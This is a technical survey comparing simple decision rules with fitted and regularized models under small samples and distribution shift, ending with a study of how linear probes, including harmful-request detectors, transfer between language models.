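Some simple rules come from fitted models. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) built a rule for deciding which defendants to release before trial without bail. They fitted a logistic regression to two features, age and the number of earlier failures to appear in court, then rescaled the weights and rounded them to whole numbers. For example, a defendant aged 21 to 25 gets 6 points, and one aged 31 to 50 gets 2. One earlier failure adds 6 points, and two add 8. If judges released everyone below 10.5 points, a 40-year-old with two earlier failures (10 points)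 would be released without bail, but a 24-year-old with one (12 points) would have to post it.

Jung and colleagues used 165,000 cases of nonviolent offenses from one large city to compare the rule with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. The random forest was trained on all 64 available features, but the two performed almost identically. With the cutoff at 10.5, the rule would release 84% of defendants, compared with the 69% actually released, and the estimated share who fail to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%.

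Part of that estimate depends on a model, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Jung and colleagues checked how much a factor known only to the judges could distort it. A factor that doubled the odds of release and doubled or halved the odds of failing to appear typically changed the estimated rate by about half a percentage point.

On 22 public datasets with an average of 38 features, rules with at most five features and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 reached an average AUROC of 0.87. Logistic regression on all the features did about as well, but a random forest reached 0.92. The extra features therefore made almost no difference to the linear models, but were much more useful to the random forest, which can represent more complicated relations.

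Rounding the weights did little harm. For rules with one to ten features, it lowered the average AUROC by less than one percentage point. Jung and colleagues explain this by treating simplification as random noise added to a more accurate score. If the scores within each class are normally distributed and the noise has γ times their variance, then

new AUROC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old AUROC) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an old AUROC of 0.92, noise with a quarter of the variance lowers it only to 0.90, while noise with equal variance lowers it to 0.84. A classifier can therefore tolerate fairly large errors in its weights, because it needs only to put positive cases above negative ones.

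### Larger samples and stronger competitors

Linear regression is a weak benchmark if the true relation isn't linear. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) therefore tested take-the-best against a small neural network, a decision-tree method and two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to stored examples. The task was again to say which of two German cities was larger, using nine yes-or-no cues for 83 cities.

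Take-the-best did better than the other methods when training data were scarce, and almost as well as they did when most of the data were available. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, the other methods moved ahead at around 40% of the data. Chater and colleagues concluded that the task was a poor way to tell the methods apart, because they all performed so similarly.

Their test favored the flexible methods because it measured accuracy on all pairs of cities, including the training pairs. A method that memorizes its training data does well on such a test, especially when the training set is large. Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 with separate test data, and take-the-best was then more accurate than the flexible methods at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that a further analysis of 20 datasets usually gave the same result.

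The flexible methods in these tests had little protection against overfitting on so few examples. Chater and colleagues mention simulations by Persson and Juslin (1999) in which ridge regression beat take-the-best on the same city task when data were scarce. The simple rule is supposed to do best on small samples, so this result suggests that adding a penalty makes a fitted model much more competitive.

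A larger training sample can also reverse the ranking. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), reanalyzed one of the original 20 datasets, which had prices and ten cues for 22 houses. They trained take-the-best and ordinary regression on some of the 231 pairs of houses and tested them on the rest. Take-the-best predicted better after 20 training pairs, and regression predicted better after 100.

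### Simple rules as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues showed that the same kind of model can produce tallying, take-the-best or regression, depending on the strength of its prior, which is an assumption about the weights made before seeing any data. They derive tallying from ridge regression, which shrinks weights toward zero.

A ridge penalty is equivalent to assuming that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η². The size of the penalty is

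θ = σ²/η²

where σ² is the noise variance. A small η is a strong prior, because it makes large weights very unlikely.

The "half-ridge" model also assumes that the directions of the cues are known, as in Dawes's version of tallying. If each cue is coded so that its weight should be positive, the prior becomes the positive half of the bell curve. The average weight under this prior is η√(2/π), or about 0.8η, for every cue.

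As η shrinks toward zero, so do all the weights. Dividing them all by η doesn't change which of two houses has the higher total, so it doesn't change the choice between them. As the prior gets stronger, the training data have less effect on these rescaled weights. In the limit, each rescaled weight equals √(2/π) regardless of the data, so the model adds up the cues with equal weights, which is tallying.

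As η grows, the prior has less influence, and the model becomes a linear regression whose weights must have the given signs. At intermediate values, the weights differ between cues, but less than the regression weights do. Ordinary ridge regression has a different limit because its prior doesn't specify the signs of the weights. A very strong penalty makes its weights proportional to each cue's own association with the outcome, much as a very strong penalty turns a probe into a difference in means.

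Take-the-best needs another model, which learns the directions from data and makes a separate prediction for each cue. In the prediction for floor area, for example, the weight on floor area is free and a penalty pushes the weights on the other cues toward zero. Without the penalty, all the predictions are the same as in ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong penalty, each prediction uses only its own cue, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity.

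In the house example, the weight on floor area would be 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.8, in favor of house A. The garage, the fireplace and the age of the house would have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in favor of house B, and the neighborhood would have no effect because the houses are tied on it. The model picks A, as take-the-best does, if it follows the single largest prediction, but picks B, as tallying does, if it counts how many predictions favor each house.

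Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 original datasets. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 pairs, used about 20 prior strengths, and repeated each test 1,000 times with different training pairs.

| Model | Simple rule against regression | Best prior strength |
|---|---|---|
| Directions given (half-ridge) | Regression beat tallying at all sample sizes | Intermediate in all 20 datasets |
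| Directions learned, tallying | Tallying won in 11 of 20 with 10 and 20 pairs | Intermediate in all 20 datasets |
| Directions learned, take-the-best | Take-the-best won in 18 of 20 with 10 and 20 pairs | Usually intermediate |

The half-ridge result shows that much of tallying's advantage arose because regression sometimes gave a cue a weight with the wrong sign when it had to learn the directions from a few pairs. Once the directions were fixed, the sizes of the weights were worth estimating even from ten pairs. Katsikopoulos and colleagues likewise found that, in very small samples, correct directions mattered far more than the order of the cues.

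### Does it ever help to ignore information?

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that using more information or computation can reduce accuracy, even when it takes no extra time or effort, because it adds variance. They also stress that no rule works well in every environment.

Parpart and colleagues reply that discarding information is never the best option in principle. They accept that take-the-best often beats ordinary regression, but attribute this to regression overfitting the data. A model with a suitable prior can give weak evidence a small weight instead of none. It can also keep learning as data accumulate, whereas tallying weights all cues equally even when the data show that one is much better than another.

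The two sides agree on most of the statistics. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves cite the success of ridge regression. The disagreement is mainly about which methods to compare. Ignoring information can help when the only alternative is a regression without a penalty, but it is hard to justify when a regression with a well-chosen penalty is available.

Choosing the penalty well is the difficult part. The guarantee that more information can't hurt applies to a model whose prior matches the environment. For the 20 datasets, Parpart and colleagues identified the best prior strength from accuracy on the test pairs. This shows that a better setting than the simple rule existed, but not that someone with ten training pairs could have found it. Finding a good setting may be easier than this suggests, because in the models that learned directions the best strength was roughly the same for all three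 sample sizes. A developer could therefore reuse a setting that worked on similar problems.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, found a way to make the choice less risky. The usual default of zero amounts to assuming that no cue has any effect, so they shrank the weights toward those of a simple rule instead, by minimizing

squared training error + θ × (squared distance from the rule's weights)

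The procedure fits tallying or take-the-best to the training data, then uses the result as the default. As θ increases, the model goes from being close to ordinary regression to making the same choices as the simple rule.

They tested this on the same 20 datasets with 50 training pairs. Ridge regression did well overall but lost accuracy when the penalty was too strong. The models that defaulted to tallying or take-the-best did well across the whole range of penalties, because at worst an excessive penalty turned them into a reasonable rule. But the default had to be sensible. When the researchers used regression weights shuffled among the cues as the default, a strong penalty seriously reduced accuracy.

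In a more recent reply, *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) defends stopping early on different grounds, considering someone who doesn't know how reliable their own evidence is. Bogdan proves that if very unreliable or very reliable evidence is likely enough, the best policy is to stop after a limited number of good cues. Bogdan also proves that, under a further condition, this policy makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best.

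This doesn't refute Parpart and colleagues, because "best" means different things in the two arguments. Bogdan's policy minimizes expected free energy, which includes a penalty for becoming more committed to a view about one's own reliability. Each extra cue adds to that penalty, so stopping can be best even if another cue would make the prediction more accurate.

Bogdan also tested the idea on seven language models by varying how long they reasoned before answering. On questions without a settled answer, such as ethical dilemmas and forecasts of one-off events, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26). Matched questions with definite answers showed no such loss. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, weaker in the two most advanced, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. The experiment is indirect evidence about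 take-the-best, because a reasoning step is only loosely comparable to a cue and long answers can get worse for other reasons.

Parpart and colleagues also tested the models on unfamiliar objects. In their main tests, a house in a test pair could already have appeared in a training pair with a different house. When they instead trained on all pairs from a few objects and tested on new ones, every model's accuracy fell by a few percentage points. It fell more for models close to ordinary regression than for those close to the simple rules, especially with small training sets. The new objects still came from the same dataset, so this was a mild test.

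## Does the case for simplicity survive a change in the data?

The bias-variance argument for simple methods assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training sample. If they don't, a simple method may lose more or less accuracy than a flexible one, depending on what has changed.

In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) distinguish two kinds of change in data. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the relation between inputs and correct answers, while regression shift changes that relation. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect harmful requests in short chat messages. Using it on long documents is a covariate shift if the same features of an activation still indicate harm. But if the harmful training messages all came from one website and shared its formatting, using the probe on messages from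 elsewhere involves regression shift, because the relation between formatting and harm changes. Many real shifts involve both.

### When only the inputs change

For least squares, the effect of covariate shift on variance is easy to derive. Let X be a table with one training input per row, centered on zero, and let the correct answers be y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the true weights and ε is noise with variance σ². The estimated weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Substituting for y shows that they miss the true weights by

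(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

These errors have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. With many examples, XᵀX is close to nΣ_train, where Σ_train is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The error in a prediction is the new input multiplied by the errors in the weights. Squaring it and averaging over the noise and the new inputs gives

variance = (σ²/n) × tr(Σ_train⁻¹Σ_new)

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Without a shift, the trace is just the number of weights. If the directions are uncorrelated, it is a sum of ratios, each direction's variance in use divided by its variance in training. A direction that hardly varied in training but varies a lot in use therefore adds a large error.

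Take two uncorrelated directions with training variances of 1 and 0.01. In use, both have a variance of 1, and σ²/n is 0.01. Before the shift, the full fit has an error of 0.01 × (1 + 1) = 0.02. After it, the error is 0.01 × (1 + 100) = 1.01. A simpler model that drops the second direction avoids the factor of 100, but its bias is the squared true weight of that direction times the direction's variance. Leaving out the noise, the errors are:

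| Model | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full fit | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Second direction dropped, true weight 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.26 |
| Second direction dropped, true weight 2 | 0.05 | 4.01 |

Dropping the direction reduces error if its true weight is below 1, both before and after the shift, because the shift multiplies the bias and the variance in that direction by 100. But a wrong choice adds 100 times as much error after the shift. Dropping a direction with a weight of 2, for example, adds 0.03 to the error on the original data and 3 on the new data.

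Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, study the same choice when there are more weights than examples. They compare ridge regression with principal component regression, which uses only the major directions, the few in which the training inputs vary most. If the new inputs vary no more than the old ones along the minor directions, ridge regression does about as well as it would without a shift. If they vary much more, its excess error with n training examples can fall as slowly as 1/√n, while that of principal component regression falls as 1/n. The 1/n rate requires the true signal to lie mainly in the major directions, as in the example with a weight of 0.5.

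Without that knowledge, the theoretical case for simplicity is weaker. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier result for models with fewer weights than examples. If the model family contains the true relation, ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting has essentially the best possible worst-case error under covariate shift, even with no data from the new distribution.

A shift also doesn't always call for a stronger penalty. Patil and colleagues prove that the best ridge penalty can be negative under either kind of shift, and a negative penalty enlarges the weights instead of shrinking them. For example, if a regression shift increases every true weight by a fifth, even a perfect fit to the old data will predict values that are too small, and shrinking the weights will make this worse.

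### Misleading cues

A simple method that relies on the wrong feature can fail when that feature's relation to the class changes. Suppose one entry of an activation reflects a concept and averages 2 for positive examples and −2 for negative ones. Another entry reflects formatting and averages 3 for the first of two formats and −3 for the second. Both entries have noise with variance 1. In training, 90% of positive examples have the first format and 90% of negative examples have the second. In use, format is unrelated to the class.

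The class averages differ by 4 in the concept entry and by 4.8 in the format entry, so a difference-in-means probe gives formatting the larger weight. Linear discriminant analysis divides each difference by the variance within a class. That variance is 4.24 for the format entry, because a tenth of the examples in each class have the other class's usual format. The correction therefore cuts the format entry's weight to about a quarter of the concept entry's. With unlimited training data, the accuracies are:

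| Probe | Data like the training data | Format unrelated to class |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 92% | 58% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 98% | 93% |
| Either, if format always matched class in training | over 99.9% | 54% |
| Concept entry alone | 98% | 98% |

Here the extra estimation in discriminant analysis helps a great deal, because the training data contain exceptions to the cue and the method uses them. If there are no exceptions, the two probes are identical and both fail, and more data of the same kind would not help.

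Large networks often make the same mistake. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, describe simplicity bias as the tendency of deep networks to rely on simple features, such as textures and backgrounds, even when fitting the data requires more complex ones. To measure this bias, they joined photographs to handwritten digits. The photograph determined the correct label, but the digit also matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training examples. They then randomized the pairing to test how much each model depended on the digits. Both linear probes and fully fine-tuned networks were susceptible to the bias.

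So a flexible method may ignore the complex feature it could have learned, while a restricted method can still use a misleading cue if the cue is simple. Trivedi and colleagues also cite a more hopeful finding by Kirichenko and others that networks relying on a misleading cue have often learned the right feature as well, and that retraining only the final classifier on a small, rebalanced dataset can make them use that feature. A low-capacity method works there because the cue no longer predicts the label in the new data.

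A related problem is underspecification, where many models fit the training data about equally well but behave differently on other data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the locations of cities. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. They trained it on groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on mixed groups.

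The models' final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models scored 30% or more. Median accuracy on new questions like those in training was 89%, and models that failed on mixed groups often did as well on these questions as models that succeeded. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

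### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. They call the training distribution, with its labels, the source domain and the new one the target domain. For every classifier in a given class,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence is twice the largest difference between how often two classifiers in the class disagree on source inputs and how often the same two disagree on target inputs. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the class can achieve.

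The proof compares the trained classifier with that best joint classifier. On the source domain, the two can disagree no more often than the sum of their errors. Moving to the target domain can raise their disagreement by at most half the divergence. Adding the joint classifier's target error gives the bound. If a developer estimates the divergence from m′ unlabelled examples per domain, the bound gains a sampling term that depends on the VC dimension. This dimension is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way.

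| Term | Effect of a larger class of classifiers |
|---|---|
| Source error | Can fall through a better fit, or rise through overfitting |
| Divergence | Rises or stays the same, because there are more pairs to compare |
| Sampling term | Rises with the VC dimension |
| λ | Falls or stays the same, because there are more candidates |

To apply the bound to the formatting example, suppose format always matched class in training. A probe that uses only the concept entry errs 2.3% of the time in each domain. The best joint classifier among probes that read both entries is at least as good, so λ is at most 0.046. The trained probe has almost no source error but a target error of 46%, so half the divergence must be at least 0.41. If the developer allows only probes that read the concept entry, the divergence is zero, because that entry's distribution hasn't changed. The bound on target error is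 then about 7%, and the actual target error is 2.3%.

Restricting capacity helped here because it removed the feature that shifted. An ordinary linear probe lacks this protection because it can use any direction in activation space, including the one for formatting.

The bound rarely gives a useful number. A linear probe on 4,096 entries has a VC dimension of 4,097, so reducing the sampling term to 0.1 would take about 260 million unlabelled examples from each domain. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that λ is usually intractable to compute and makes the bound very loose in many cases. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that when λ is large, there is no guarantee that the source classifier will do well on the target.

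Ben-David and colleagues suggest an easier way to get a rough estimate of the divergence, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it succeeds easily, the domains differ in ways that classifiers of that kind can exploit. This test doesn't need target labels, but without them it can't detect a change in which answers are correct.

### Population drift

The bound is consistent with simple methods doing better under shift, but does not imply that they will. David Hand, a statistician who worked on credit scoring, argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that they often do in practice. He observes that simple classifiers capture the large differences between classes first, and that further refinement adds less and less. On ten randomly chosen datasets, linear discriminant analysis achieved at least 85% of the improvement that the best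 published method made over always guessing the most common class. Hand expects the large differences to persist when a population changes, and the fine detail to disappear.

To test this, Hand used data on personal loans from a UK bank between 1993 and 1997. He fitted linear discriminant analysis and a decision tree to every second customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to the other customers up to the 60,000th. The tree's mistakes were less costly at first, but its lead began to shrink around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so a bank that waited to see which customers repaid could not have used either model until about the time the tree started losing its lead.

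This evidence comes from one dataset and two methods, and Hand describes a lead that shrank but did not reverse. Jerome Friedman also disputed the conclusion in a *Comment* (2006) on the paper, pointing out that discriminant analysis made nearly six times as many errors as the best method on one of the ten datasets. He agrees that drift is a reason to fit the training data less closely, but sees no reason why an older method would do so by the right amount. Modern methods let the developer set that amount through a penalty, and Friedman advises using a stronger penalty than the one chosen by cross-validation.

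Hand accepts this advice in his *Rejoinder* (2006), but adds that a heavily penalized modern method has no clear advantage over a simple one if nobody knows how much extra penalty the drift requires. He also concedes that he has no large collection of examples of complex models failing, partly because critics could answer any single example with a more elaborate model built for that kind of drift.

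Drift favors some kinds of simplicity over others. Hand quotes the credit analyst Bruce Hoadley, who warned that any variable's relationships may change in the future and advised, "So don't make any variable dominant." This advice counts against take-the-best, which often decides on a single cue, and in favor of tallying, which spreads the decision across all of them.

### Fine-tuning that distorts pretrained features

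Fine-tuning can do worse than a linear probe under distribution shift because it can distort the pretrained features, a separate problem from noisy estimates. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with pretrained image models by comparing full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a final linear layer on the model's frozen features.

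A small example shows how fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing when the data changes. Let the correct output be x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has produced the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the model multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at zero. In every training example, x₂ is zero. Linear probing changes only v, which settles at 1, so the model computes x₁ + x₂ correctly. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together and stops when their product is 1, with v at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. It leaves b₂ at 1 because x₂ is always zero in training. The fine-tuned model therefore computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is correct on the training data but gives x₂ a weight that is 21% too low.

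The example contains no noise, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Nor would stopping early, since v never rises above 0.79. In the experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones:

| Method | Average accuracy, no shift | Average accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

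Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets, and the two exceptions were close copies of the original data. Fine-tuning also did better when the pretrained features were worse. The training sets ranged from 20,000 examples to more than a million, so scarce data doesn't explain the results.

The best method overall trained every weight, starting from the linear probe's solution. The final layer therefore needed little further change, and the features moved far less. In the small example, v would start at 1 and fine-tuning would change nothing. The damage came from how fine-tuning changed the features, and starting from the probe's solution avoided most of it without reducing capacity.

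Later results are more mixed. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a shift between two sets of small photographs, fine-tuning scored 90% and linear probing 82%. Kumar and colleagues had found 82% for fine-tuning and 85% for linear probing. On a shift from sketches to other kinds of picture, linear probing still led, 80% to 45%. *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (2026) cites studies in which tuning only selected layers, or averaging the fine-tuned weights with others, recovered part of the robustness lost in fine-tuning.

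Freezing the features fails if the task needs features that pretraining didn't provide. *AdapterTune* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with small low-rank adapters on frozen image models in 15 settings. Full fine-tuning won in four, all with a small model on two datasets of images very unlike its pretraining data. With a larger model, the adapters won by 6.5 points on one of these datasets, a set of food photographs. The shift was between pretraining and the new task, not between training and test data.

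Two studies of language models support the emphasis on feature quality. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave each answer to a known question an arbitrary new label, so that every place in Europe became "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned eleven models on some of the places and tested them on the rest. They repeated this for other kinds of facts, covering 70 relations in all. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how accurately a linear probe could recover the original answers. This accuracy correlated 0.87 to 0.92 with success on the held-out items, and it predicted that success better than the model's ability to state the original facts did.

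Yang and Park found that the models whose weights changed least during fine-tuning tended to generalize best. When they added a penalty on changes to the models' internal representations, models with poor representations could no longer fit even the training task well. Accuracy on familiar questions then ranged from 10% to 86% across models, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed groups rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Limiting what fine-tuning can change may therefore reveal poor representations that a more flexible fit would hide.

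### Is the bias-variance argument irrelevant when the model is wrong?

Some philosophers use the bias-variance tradeoff to defend simple rules for altruistic decisions with very long-term effects. In the forum post *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the tradeoff is irrelevant if the problem is a misspecified model, meaning one that leaves out or misdescribes something important. For a decision-maker who has overlooked a major consequence, that omission is a greater danger than noisy estimates. DiGiovanni also doubts that a rule's good record on everyday decisions shows how well it will do over much longer periods.

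The best reply starts from the bias-variance decomposition, which already includes misspecification. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, identifies misspecification with the bias term, which low variance can outweigh. In Brighton's example, police want to locate the home of a burglar in Baltimore County from the sites of 15 burglaries. A detailed probability model using all 15 sites finds almost the exact address, while the average of the locations is about 1.5 km off. With fewer than nine burglaries, the average is closer.

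A developer can also measure variance without knowing the true relation, by refitting a probe on resampled training data and seeing how much its scores on new, unlabelled inputs change. If the scores change a lot, the probe is unreliable on those inputs, whatever the right answers are.

This shows that "irrelevant" is too strong, but it doesn't rescue the argument for simple rules, because the burglar's home doesn't move. Brighton lists changes in the inputs and in their relation to the output as sources of uncertainty beyond noise, bias and variance. After such a change, the bias depends on the new relation, which the old data may not reveal. In the two-direction example, the same simple model had an error of 0.26 or 4.01, depending on a weight that mattered little before the shift.

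A defender of simplicity therefore needs an additional claim about the world, such as Hand's view that coarse patterns outlast fine ones. Hand's view is plausible for loan applicants but false for a probe that has learned to detect formatting. DiGiovanni's objection is strongest where nobody can check such a claim. It is weaker for probes and steering vectors, because their developers can collect unfamiliar inputs and test on them.

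### Choosing capacity for data that will change

Cross-validation tests a method on held-out parts of the training data, so it estimates error on more data from the same source. If the inputs change, the errors in each direction need different weights, and the ranking of methods can reverse. Add a third direction to the earlier example, keeping σ²/n at 0.01:

| Direction | Variance in training | Variance in use | True weight |
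|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Any |
| B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the developer must choose between a full fit and a model that uses only A. On the training distribution, the full fit has an error of 0.03 and the simple model 0.0525, so a developer who relies on accurate cross-validation will choose the full fit. In use, the full fit has an error of 1.02 and the simple model 0.30. The full fit is better on the original data because of B but worse on the new data because of C.

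A misleading cue causes a worse failure because every part of the training data contains it, so a probe that relies on formatting passes each test. No general correction is safe. Friedman expects cross-validation to choose too little regularization under drift, but Patil and colleagues show that some shifts call for less regularization.

Holding out whole domains comes closer to testing how a method handles a change in the data. The developer groups the data by source, such as dataset, topic, language or text format, then trains on all groups but one and tests on the group left out. The developer repeats this for each group and picks the capacity or penalty with the best average or worst-case result. *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* uses this kind of protocol for classifiers on frozen features. In the formatting example, a held-out dataset with a different link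 between format and class would expose the reliance on format.

If the developer has some labelled examples from the new setting, they can also train on those. Ben-David and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of source and target error, with a weight that depends on the divergence between the domains, the number of examples from each and the complexity of the classifier. On a sentiment classification task, intermediate weights did better than using either domain alone or counting every example equally.

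Testing on held-out domains won't reveal a misleading cue that all of them share. The number of domains matters more than the number of examples in each. If a method's accuracy varies between domains with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its average over five domains has a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many examples each contains. Comparing two methods domain by domain reduces this uncertainty if both are less accurate on the same domains.

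Better selection can't fix every method. When Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning improved only from 59.3% to 61.3%, well below linear probing at 67.1%. Scores obtained this way are also too optimistic, because the winning setting leads partly by luck on those particular data. A developer who selects on held-out domains therefore needs at least one more domain, unused until the end, to estimate how well the chosen method will work.

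## Which linear probes transfer best to unfamiliar inputs?

Linear probes of the same size can be built in different ways, ranging from taking a plain average to fitting the training data closely. In a comparison across 30 pairs of language models, the plain average usually worked best when researchers moved a probe from one model to another. When the model stays the same but the dataset changes, results are mixed, and the training data often matter more than the fitting method.

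### Three ways to choose a direction

Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference-in-means direction, Δμ, by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, Σ. This gives more weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary little.

Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, but *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that it finds the same direction as discriminant analysis when data is unlimited and both classes have the same covariance. If a probe can separate the training classes perfectly and its weights are not penalized, logistic regression instead approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

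Alpman and Altun move between discriminant analysis and the difference in means by shrinking the covariance toward the identity matrix I:

Σ(γ) = (1 − γ)Σ + γτI

w(γ) = Σ(γ)⁻¹Δμ

Here τ is the average variance of an activation entry within a class. Setting γ to 0 gives full discriminant analysis, and setting it to 1 gives the difference in means.

Suppose the class averages differ by 2 in direction A, which has a variance of 4, and by 1 in direction B, which has a variance of 0.1. Full discriminant analysis gives B 20 times the weight of A. Shrinking both variances halfway to their average (γ = 0.5) lowers that ratio to 1.4, and shrinking them all the way (γ = 1) lowers it to 0.5. The large weight on B helps only if B varies as little in use as it did in training.

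### The first case for difference-in-means

Marks and Tegmark proposed difference-in-means probes, which they called mass-mean probes. They consider a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not quite perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts away from the unrelated feature to reduce its interference, which helps on data similar to the training set but moves the probe off the truth direction. The difference in means stays on the truth direction because the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes. Marks and Tegmark therefore corrected for covariance only when the test statements came from the training dataset.

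Marks and Tegmark compared difference-in-means probes with logistic regression on three Llama 2 models, using short statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. The difference-in-means probes generalized to other datasets about as well as logistic regression on the two larger models, but did worse on the smallest. Marks and Tegmark report a clear advantage for these probes only in changing the model's output, although Alpman and Altun cite the paper as showing that they generalize better.

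Probes also transferred better after training on statements together with their opposites, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published accuracies with those of a classifier given only the wording. After training on "larger than" and testing on "smaller than", the wording classifier scored 0%, and the difference-in-means probe scored 7% on the 13-billion-parameter model. A score that far below 50% means the probe got almost every statement backwards, as it would if it had detected whether the first number was larger. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the same method scored 55%.

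The layer a probe reads can matter just as much. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. On negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 again got almost everything backwards, with an AUROC close to 0, while probes from the middle layers worked well. These results fit a hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that generalization across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe.

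### Moving a probe to another model

A probe trained on one model is useless on an unrelated one without some translation, because the activations can differ in width and the same entry can stand for different things in each model. Alpman and Altun ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. This method requires no labelled examples for the new model.

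They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which give 30 ordered pairs, and four core tasks:

- telling harmful requests from harmless ones (hh-rlhf)
- telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that contain alarming words (XSTest)
- telling true answers from false ones (TruthfulQA)
- telling hard math problems from easy ones (MATH-500).

The training sets had only 108 to 300 examples. Only the model changed in three of the four tasks, but for XSTest the dataset changed too, because the probes were trained on a different collection of prompts.

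These are the AUROCs on the new model for the first 12 pairs. Logistic regression used the penalty that worked best in cross-validation on the old model.

| Task | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | Difference in means (γ = 1) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| XSTest | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
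| MATH-500 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Transfer improved with every increase in shrinkage on all four tasks. Alpman and Altun then added Llama and OLMo, which gave 18 new pairs. The difference in means still transferred best on every task, but transfer improved steadily with shrinkage on only two. Its lead over logistic regression was again about 0.07 on XSTest and MATH-500, but less than 0.004 on the other two tasks.

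A lead of 0.06 or 0.07 in AUROC can make a large difference to a working monitor. With thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms on XSTest's safe prompts, transferred difference-in-means probes caught 81% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 51% for logistic regression. Alpman and Altun set those thresholds using other safe XSTest prompts. When they instead used harmless prompts from an unrelated collection, the difference-in-means probes wrongly flagged 31% of the safe XSTest prompts.

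Developers who still have the original training texts would usually do better to retrain the probe on the new model. A transferred probe did only as well as one trained on the new model with at most four labelled examples for XSTest, about 20 for hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 for MATH-500.

If several older models are available, developers can average their transferred difference-in-means probes. Averaging closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap to probes trained on the new model on datasets other than hh-rlhf, which had almost no gap. Fitting one logistic regression to pooled data from all the older models did better on TruthfulQA (0.85 against 0.82) but worse on XSTest (0.92 against 0.98) and MATH-500 (0.74 against 0.78).

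### Why closer fits transferred worse

Cross-validation on the model that the probe was trained on selected a penalty that was too weak for transfer to a new model. On TruthfulQA, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 lowered AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87, but raised it on the new model from 0.81 to 0.82.

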